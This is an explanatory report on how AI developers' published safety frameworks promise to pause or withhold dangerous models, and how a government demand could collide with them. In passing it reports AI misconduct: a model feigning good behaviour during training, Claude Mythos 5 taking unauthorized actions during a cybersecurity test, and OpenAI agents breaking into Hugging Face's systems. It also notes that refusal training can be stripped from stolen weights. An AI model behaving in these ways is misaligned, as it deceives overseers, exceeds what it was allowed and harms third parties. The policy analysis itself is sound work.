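# Developer promises to pause or withhold AI models, and government power to override them

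## What are pause and non-deployment promises, and how could a government collide with them?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. By late 2025, at least 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Some of these companies promise to stop training a model, or not to release a finished one, when they can't adequately protect against its risks.

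The companies wrote those promises mostly with terrorists, criminals and misbehaving models in mind. But governments want powerful AI too, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president direct private industry for national defense. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in a dispute over what the military could do with a model already on sale. Whether a company could keep a promise to pause or withhold a model under similar pressure depends first on what it promised.

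### Where the promises came from

The idea dates from 2023, when METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was advising companies on what it called responsible scaling policies. "Scaling" is shorthand for making AI systems more capable. Anthropic published the first such policy on September 19, 2023, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. METR explained the approach a week later in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. It said a developer should name the test results that would make it unsafe to continue, state what protections it needs, and test often enough to catch early warnings. The developer should be prepared to pause if its protections lag behind, and should let outsiders check that it is doing all this.

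The policies appealed partly because people who disagreed about AI could all support them. Someone who expected catastrophe soon would expect the policy to restrict development soon, while someone who thought the worry premature would expect to run some tests and carry on. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since.

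Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, gives their basic form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are.

Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. A model crosses the threshold if it can coach a malicious person, question by question, until that person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from extracting the coaching. It may also keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run) only where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both should not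 deploy the model or even store it. Since there is little point in building a model one may not store, this probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

Nobody can give novices a model and see whether they produce a weapon, so developers use easier stand-ins, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these would probably be little help in making a weapon, but doing well doesn't show that a model would help, so a careful developer leaves a margin and acts early. Much therefore depends on the company's own judgment. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A government that wanted a model released could argue that the model had not reached the threshold, without challenging the promise itself.

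### Halting a model, withholding it and restricting its use

A pause commitment is a promise to stop or delay training a model until stated safeguards are in place. OpenAI has promised to halt further development if a model reaches Critical, the top level of its danger scale, until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

A non-deployment commitment is a promise not to release a model, or not to use it inside the company, until stated safeguards are in place. Amazon, for example, promises not to deploy a model that crosses one of its thresholds until it has safeguards that deal with the risk.

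A usage policy is a developer's set of rules for what customers may do with a model that is already available. According to an account from Fudan University, Anthropic has held to two well-known rules, which bar customers from using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and from building it into fully autonomous weapons.

Pause and non-deployment commitments concern whether a model is built or made available, while usage policies concern what it is used for once it is available. Anthropic keeps the two in separate documents. Its current framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the Usage Policy and to research on social effects.

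Developers need promises about training as well as release because an unreleased model can still do harm. Thieves can steal its weights, and developers may be able to catch some faults, such as a model feigning good behavior, only during training. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, restricts deployment if it can't make a model safe enough for users, and pauses development if it can't secure the model against theft. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the level called High needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the more severe Critical level also needs them during development.

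METR compared 12 frameworks in December 2025 and found that nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Six companies had both, and Cohere had neither. The count is generous because it includes NVIDIA, based on a sentence about having mechanisms to pause development "when necessary," and an Anthropic policy that the company has since replaced.

Safeguards and usage rules also overlap more than their definitions suggest. In METR's original bioweapons example, usage restrictions are one way a developer might make a dangerous model safe enough to deploy, along with monitoring and training the model to refuse. So if a customer gets the restrictions lifted, the developer may lose part of its justification for releasing the model to that customer.

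### Promises their makers can rewrite

These promises are voluntary, and the developer can amend them. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document," and has issued nine versions since 2023. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The February 2026 version dropped the earlier promise to hold back regardless of what rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post on that change, acknowledges that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself not to.

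Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the old framework's critical thresholds. The rewrite may well be sensible, since much of the document dated from 2023, but it also came just as the old thresholds were supposed to start constraining OpenAI.

METR allowed for an exception from the beginning. A developer might in some scenarios continue scaling if it found its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of stopping it. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. METR wrote the clause with competitors in mind, and made no provision for a government that wanted the developer to keep going. It mentioned governments as bodies to warn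 and to work with on limits for everyone. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and said that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

California's Senate Bill 53 now gives these promises some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Each company still writes its own framework, including the thresholds.

### Six things a government might demand

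In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A pause like this could bring a developer into conflict with a government, because an intelligence agency would like to have a model that good at breaking into computers, and so the ability that makes the developer stop may also attract the government's interest.

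The government's demands could vary widely. The demands below run roughly from those that would require the least of the developer to those that would require the most.

1. Priority access to a released model. The developer serves the government ahead of other customers, for instance when computing capacity is short.
2. A released model without its usage restrictions, so that an agency can use it for purposes the developer forbids.
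3. A finished model that the developer has withheld.
4. A model with its safeguards removed, such as its trained habit of refusing certain requests or the filters that screen its answers.
5. Retraining, in which the developer trains the model further so that it behaves as the government wants.
6. Resumption of a training run that the developer has halted.

A government can demand priority access to a model without conflicting with any safety promise. Making a developer lift usage restrictions overrides its usage policy. A demand for a withheld model conflicts with a non-deployment commitment. A demand to strip safeguards or retrain a model may also conflict with one, if the developer had made those safeguards a condition of releasing the model. Only a demand to resume training directly conflicts with a pause commitment.

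Whether a government demand conflicts with a promise depends heavily on the promise's wording. A promise not to release a model to the public does not clearly rule out giving it to one government agency with good security. METR's 2023 example took a strict reading and counted use inside the company as deployment. But Anthropic's current policy exempts trusted users from some of its filters, and an agency might hope to be one of them.

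The form in which the government gets the model also matters. An agency that uses it through the developer's servers depends on the developer for every change. Karnofsky's primer points out that anyone with the weights may be able to undo refusal training, so a government that obtained the weights of a withheld model could remove the safeguards and retrain it without the developer. Resuming a halted training run without the company is harder, unless the government takes over its code and computing clusters. The government would need engineers to resume building something their employer had decided not to build.

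Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model on November 30, 2026. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the training delay and that the aim was a higher standard of safety. A government that wanted the model sooner would be opposing a management decision at least as much as a published promise.

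A government may also want the opposite, a halt that the developer does not want. Amodei has asked for something close to this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the law should contain speed limits. Ortutay reports a call to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises a more drastic possibility, in which a government project takes so much of the available computing power that nobody else can train a frontier model. A pause commitment would not prevent such demands, because the company never promised to keep going.

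### Requests, inducements, threats and orders

Any of these demands can reach a company as a request, an inducement, a threat or a legal order.

A request leaves the company free to decline. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from seven companies in July, and eventually from 15, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). An inducement adds a reward for agreeing, most obviously a contract. Anthropic won a Defense Department contract in July 2025, and Claude then became, according to Fudan University, the first frontier model authorized to run on the government's classified networks.

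A threat adds a penalty for refusing, such as lost business or a later order, but doesn't oblige the company to do anything. Only an order is compulsion in the strict sense, because the company must obey it or face legal punishment. In practice the categories are hard to separate, since a request from a very large customer usually carries an implied threat, and a company may give in to a threat without ever learning whether the government could have carried it out.

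If a developer can amend its promise, a quiet government request may endanger that promise more than a formal order would. A company that receives an order can cite it to its employees and perhaps to a judge. If the company instead gives in to a quiet request, it can first revise its framework, publish the new version on the day it takes effect, as Anthropic's rules allow, and then hand over the model without breaking any promise then in force.

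## What has Anthropic promised to halt or withhold, and what does its policy say about governments?

Anthropic no longer promises outright to halt or withhold a model that it can't make safe. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay a dangerous model only if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if every close competitor can make a strong case that its own models are safe. In other cases it promises only to think seriously about pausing. The policy has no clause on what happens if a government orders the company to go ahead.

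### The original promise

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the first version, from September 2023, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until the company had measures that would keep the risks acceptably low. The commitment covered both pausing training and withholding models from deployment. Anthropic later said it had applied whether or not other developers did the same.

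The measures came in steps called AI Safety Levels. A model that passed a danger threshold needed the next level's protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic detailed levels 2 and 3 but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to know what would suit models several generations away. In May 2025 it turned on the level 3 protections, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It found the cost reasonable, so it had never had to keep its promise at a level that was expensive to meet.

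Anthropic had already loosened some details in October 2024. It stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter protections, and made it a reason for more testing instead. The same revision allowed different protections for different users. A model available to everyone had to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards, while sufficiently trusted users could use a model under access controls and monitoring.

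In its own log of these changes, Anthropic mentions states mainly as a danger. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons of mass destruction. Two months later it narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees compromised by a foreign state.

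On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its more demanding thresholds, which concerns automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy.

### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, the same day as a meeting at the Pentagon about the military's use of Claude. Most of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite were about how the old policy had worked in practice. It did not mention the dispute over military use.

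One problem was that the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that their risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The company put protections in place anyway. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but that is harder when it's unclear whether a model has crossed one.

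The federal government had not acted either, and had shifted its focus to competitiveness and economic growth. The higher safety levels also looked out of reach for a single company. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that a security level meant to stop the most capable state hackers was impossible for now. RAND thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. A developer that wanted to keep the strictest version of its promise would therefore probably need help from the same government that might one day want the model.

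Anthropic could have filled in the undefined levels with requirements it knew it could meet. It decided that this would defeat the purpose and that it was better to admit the difficulty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* accepts that judgment on balance.

The new policy also argues more generally that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence what happens. This could leave the world less safe than if nobody had stopped.

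This is plausible, but weaker than it looks. Anthropic conceded that the situation had not yet arisen. Amodei, its chief executive, acknowledges that a company at the front accelerates the whole field, so a pause by the leader might also slow the others. The policy doesn't address how much it would slow them.

A government official who wanted a withheld model would very likely make the same argument to Anthropic, that someone worse would build it first. Anthropic has already accepted this kind of reasoning as grounds for going ahead.

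The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly at the threshold for automating AI research. There, Anthropic recommends that a developer have a strong argument that nobody could use the model, or a stolen copy of it, to cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by leading states and malicious insiders up to the developer's own chief executive. The developer should also have a strong argument that the model itself is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

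Anthropic's own plan for that threshold is to do ambitious security research, keep central records of critical development activity and have AI search them for trouble, test its models' behavior systematically, and publish what it finds. It also aims to get better at breaking its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programs. The plan does not require the company to stop. Anthropic says of the wider recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

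### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's surviving promises to delay are in an appendix to its policy. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still linked to it as Anthropic's policy in mid-November. The appendix covers three situations and defines a "highly capable" model as one that Anthropic concludes crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

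| Anthropic's name for the situation | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
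| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, as best it can judge, and to delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a much better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

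The promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead is the closest thing left to the original one, but it is harder to trigger than to escape. It takes effect only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and it lapses once the company stops believing that its lead is significant. Companies rarely have clear evidence about their rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A company under pressure to proceed could easily find honest reasons to doubt its lead.

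Neither promise to delay applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. A single such competitor ends Anthropic's lead and means that not every competitor has strong safety measures. Anthropic then has no duty to delay anything, however dangerous its own model is.

For such cases, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. It could strongly consider a pause, decide against it, and still keep this commitment. The April revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), was meant to make clear that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. In its notes on that version, Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had been equally free to pause before. Having this freedom in writing would be useful if an investor complained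 about a pause.

### Has Anthropic reached the threshold?

Much depends on the definition of "highly capable," which Anthropic has changed. A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

"Dramatically" means doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and use it 3 times as efficiently, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate would produce two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

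In April, Anthropic compared its actual pace with the pace it would expect if AI weren't contributing significantly to research. Since July, the pace must also be double the fastest extended progress the company has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas before this only had to be possible.

Anthropic says it wanted to catch the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI. If AI were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, so that overall progress stayed level, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. That aim seems reasonable, but the change moved the threshold further away as the company was approaching it.

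According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in a November 10 filing that it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold.

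An outside review suggests that the judgment was close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed it by then.

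It isn't clear how the November determination affects the promises. The appendix refers to a highly capable *model*, while Anthropic's announcement was about a trend that it expects to continue. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Even if Anthropic does have a highly capable model on the way, the promise that applies when it is in the lead also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such evidence would be hard to find when OpenAI has said that one of its models may have reached the top of its danger scale for cybersecurity, although that is a different ability.

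### Pauses by choice

Anthropic has paused twice in the second half of 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in September that the company had halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Amodei's November training delay had no such trigger. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its behavior, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It will try waiting 14 days before letting a significantly stronger new model help build the next one. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days.

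Both pauses look like uses of the company's general freedom to stop, since neither announcement depended on how far Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. They are decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back when no rule requires it. Both were fairly short, and the second didn't hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose about 7 percent when trading opened.

If an agency asked Anthropic to resume training early, agreeing wouldn't violate the appendix unless one of the situations it describes applied. Amodei goes further in the November essay, writing that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That statement is stronger than any in the policy and doesn't mention competitors. But it is a remark in an essay, and it depends entirely on what the company believes.

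### Governments in the current policy

Version 3.4 does not cover a government order to release a model, hand it over or resume training. Anthropic neither promises to resist such an order nor lists one as an exception to its promises.

The policy does mention governments in other roles. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if outside bodies judged every leading developer's case for safety, perhaps under national regulation, with countries harmonizing their standards. It treats hostile states as potential thieves of model weights, and it notes that AI systems inside government may one day have the opportunity to commit serious sabotage. None of this covers a government that wants developers to move faster.

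Some of the policy's procedures would nevertheless matter if a government wanted a withheld model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it. A contract to supply such a model to the military would presumably be one of these, so the officer would at least have to consider whether it conflicted with a promise. But the officer also decides how to interpret the policy in doubtful cases, and shares the final say on whether a model can go ahead with the chief executive.

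The public might not learn much about the deal. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. It may remove passages to comply with the law, such as national security restrictions and contractual obligations. It promises to disclose each redaction and to try to give a brief reason, but warns that the reason will often be very general. Outside reviewers see more, but must also keep national security matters confidential.

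More people inside the company would know, because at least 200 employees receive the full report, as do the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Until July, everyone with regular clearance received it. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Neither measure would protect an employee who revealed classified information.

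The reports might also omit the deal. They cover models that Anthropic has deployed publicly and some of the riskier ones it uses internally. Anthropic's duty to publish an analysis between reports applies to the same two groups. A model that a single agency runs on a classified network isn't obviously in either group, unless Anthropic's own staff use it too. This gap may well be an accident of drafting, but a secret government request would fall within it.

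California may not be able to enforce the promises in the appendix to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A state law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate documents, including one it calls its Frontier Compliance Framework.

The board can change any of these rules. It must consult the Trust, but the policy gives the Trust no veto over changes. The Trust does have a veto when the marginal risk argument, that other developers' models already pose much of the danger, plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a model. In that case, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Since April, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

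These are real powers, but they come from the policy itself, so the board could take them away after a consultation.

### If a government asks for a withheld model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The company can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, so it withholds the model. An American defense agency then asks for the model.

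If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, the natural reading of the policy is that it must, for now, refuse a government agency's request to use the model. Anthropic has promised to delay deployment until it has a strong argument for safety, and letting an agency use the model looks like deployment, though the policy never defines the word. The safety argument should follow the industry-wide recommendations, which cover users backed by leading states and make no exception for the United States.

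However, the agency could help Anthropic argue that a release was safe enough. A few vetted officials on an isolated network are less likely to misuse a model than the general public, and a military network may be harder to steal from than the company's own. Anthropic might honestly conclude that such a limited release was safe enough, and its promise would then allow it. This would be harder to argue if the agency wanted a copy of the weights.

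The policy has no guidance on what Anthropic should do if the agency turned its request into an order. Refusing might be illegal, but obeying would break the promise unless the board amended the policy first.

Suppose that a rival company is a few months away from a similar model. Anthropic can no longer believe that it has a significant lead, so the promise lapses, even though the model is just as dangerous. If the rival and every other close competitor can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic must match their protections before it deploys. If even one of them can't, Anthropic has no duty to delay, though it would have to strongly consider pausing and might need the Trust's approval for a Risk Report that relied on the marginal risk argument. It could then give the agency the model without breaking its promise.

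A state-run project would have the same effect if it counted as a competitor, but the policy doesn't define that word either. In ordinary business language, a competitor is a company selling similar products. The promise to copy better protections involves comparing Anthropic's costs with its competitor's, which makes more sense for a company than for a ministry. But the arrangement was made because careless developers might set the pace, and a government laboratory could do that too. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Anthropic would probably treat a serious Chinese state project as a competitor, and the Responsible Scaling Officer has the authority to decide.

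This would give the agency considerable influence over the promise. Anthropic would probably know little about a secret Chinese project beyond what American intelligence told it. If an official who wanted the model convinced Anthropic that the project was about to catch up, the company's duty to delay would end. Anthropic would also be unlikely to have strong evidence that a secret project was safe, so its duty to match careful competitors wouldn't apply.

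If a U.S. government project counted as a competitor, the government could release Anthropic from its promise by building a comparable model, though it would then have less use for Anthropic's.

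## What do other developers' frameworks promise, and do they provide for a government order?

OpenAI and Microsoft say they will stop developing a model if they can't control its risks. Google DeepMind requires most of its safeguards only before release, and lets training continue without them. OpenAI has no rule for what to do if a government orders it to go ahead. When these companies give governments a role in their frameworks, it is mostly to advise or to receive reports.

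### The promises side by side

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the thresholds and promises the company set for itself. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act. When OpenAI (2026) published the second document in May, it said the first was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

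The current versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* date from April 2026. Meta announced its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in February. Microsoft's promise to pause is in its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which companies describe how they manage AI risks.

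| Framework | Halting training | Withholding a model | What could relax the promise | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Delays only if it is clearly ahead, or if every close competitor has strong safety measures | Same conditions | A close competitor with weak safety measures | Possible regulators and possible thieves; no clause on an order to proceed |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 15, 2025 | Halts at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | No release at the High level without adequate safeguards; some limits on internal use | A rival's dangerous model with weaker safeguards, on strict conditions | Advisers and audience; no clause on an order or on government customers |
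| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 28, 2026 | No explicit promise | No deployment if the remaining risk is too high | The company's judgment of what risk is acceptable | Regulators, advisers and recipients of reports; no clause on an order |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Continues without deployment safeguards, but needs adequate security | Safeguards before release and, for models that can do AI research, before high-risk internal use | Similar models from others; the benefits of publishing the weights | May consult them |
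| Meta, version 2, April 8, 2026 | Would develop a dangerous model once safeguards are working | Would deploy it on the same condition | The company's judgment of the remaining risk | Experts on some threats; may receive summaries of internal risks |
| Microsoft, February 2026, with its answers to the OECD | Pauses if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk | Same | The company's judgment of what is sufficient; it expects to revise the framework significantly | Partners in improving the framework |

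Amazon and xAI also have frameworks. Amazon's promise concerns deployment. The company presents its framework as following from the commitments that companies made in Seoul, and says in its report to the OECD that it tests its Nova models against the framework's danger thresholds.

xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, updated its framework on June 30. It sorts the behavior it worries about into potential for abuse, bad tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities with both good and harmful uses, such as hacking. A military or intelligence agency might well want a model with abilities of the last kind. In the previous version, from December, xAI (2025) said that the framework complied with California's law and that it planned to "continuously review and adjust" it.

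### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI tracks three abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It defines two levels of danger for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented danger. In biology, this could mean helping an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents. In AI research, it could mean producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

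Before releasing a model rated High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

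The word "specified" weakens this promise, because a company can specify a safeguard without having built it. The halt could therefore be very short. OpenAI separately requires safeguards that keep the risk low during development, so a written specification alone would not let it continue as before. The framework describes safeguards for High models in some detail but leaves the Critical standard for later, so OpenAI would have to set that standard and then judge whether it had met it.

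The promise may also be hard to enforce. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that California's law requires, but that document contains no explicit promise to halt training. It says that a model may be approved for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which only suggests that development shouldn't continue otherwise. A regulator could argue that the Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework should be read together, since OpenAI says that together they describe its practices. OpenAI could reply that the Preparedness Framework goes beyond what the law requires.

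### What OpenAI did when Astra reached Critical

OpenAI's Astra model was the first test of this promise. On August 7, when OpenAI first warned that Astra might be Critical, it also announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

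An earlier break-in makes it harder to tell how much the framework contributed to the slowdown. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its research systems. When OpenAI explained the slowdown on August 18, it cited the break-in and the evidence about Astra but not the promise to halt.

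OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28, three weeks after the first warning. Smaller-scale work had continued under stricter controls. Four days after the restart, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* calls the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

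OpenAI slowed the development of a Critical model but didn't stop it completely. This is compatible with the promise if OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards on August 7, when it listed new controls. Going ahead may also have been reasonable. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added filters and monitoring to catch what the model didn't refuse.

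Still, the episode suggests that a government in a hurry would only have had to persuade OpenAI that the safeguards were adequate, and would have had little reason to challenge the promise itself. The board can reverse management's decision about the safeguards, but nobody outside the company has to agree with it. OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still planning the update in mid-August, when Astra might already have reached that level.

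### Could an agency count as a safe user?

OpenAI's promise not to release a High model has no exception for governments, but a government agency might not need one, because OpenAI accepts several kinds of argument that a release is safe enough. One is that the model refuses dangerous requests even from people trying hard to trick it. Another, which OpenAI calls "trust-based access," is that the people who get the model won't use it in a way that risks severe harm.

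OpenAI says that it might write special usage policies that give trusted users access to more dangerous abilities, and it initially restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. An agency with vetted staff could reasonably claim to be a trusted user, so OpenAI could withhold a model from the public, give it to an agency, and still keep its promise.

This would be harder to argue if the agency wanted the model for attack. OpenAI lists catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors, hacking military or industrial systems" among the dangers of a Critical hacking model, and an American cyber command might hack an adversary's systems of either kind. OpenAI was probably thinking of criminals and hostile states, but it doesn't make an exception for hackers who work for the U.S. government.

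If the agency wanted the weights, OpenAI might have to assess the risks again, because it treats releasing weights or letting customers retrain a model as possible reasons for a new review. The public might never see the result, because OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments," and delivery to one agency may not count as one. OpenAI can also redact what it publishes when safety requires it.

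### Google DeepMind lets training continue

Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk if the company did nothing. It then requires deployment mitigations and security mitigations. Deployment mitigations, such as training the model to refuse requests and monitoring its users, are meant to stop people from misusing the model and the model from misbehaving. Security mitigations are meant to stop anyone from stealing the weights.

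If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Google DeepMind requires deployment mitigations before release, but not before "internal deployment or further development." For models that can do AI research, it also requires these mitigations before high-risk internal use, but training can continue without them. This makes some sense, because an outsider can't misuse a model that only employees can reach. But it means a government could usually ask Google DeepMind to resume training without asking it to break a promise about these safeguards.

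Security is the exception, because Google DeepMind makes it a condition of further development as well as deployment. The company can meet this condition by reaching the security level it recommends, or by deciding that its existing security is adequate, for instance because it matches what others use for similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, but that option concerns an open release, so it wouldn't justify giving an agency a private copy.

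A footnote in Google DeepMind's framework might give an agency a better route to a model. It allows the company to skip its usual assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible body inside the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. This can apply even to a model that has reached a critical level. In that case, the company says the judgment may rest on a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. A small group of officials might count as trusted testers, at least while they were only testing the model.

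*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, calls the new governance section "thin" and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. The criticism is fair, because the company itself assesses whether a release is low-risk or security is adequate, so a government that can influence that assessment doesn't need to override the rule.

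### When someone else's model is just as dangerous

Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind may relax their safeguards because of what other developers do, but OpenAI makes this much harder for itself.

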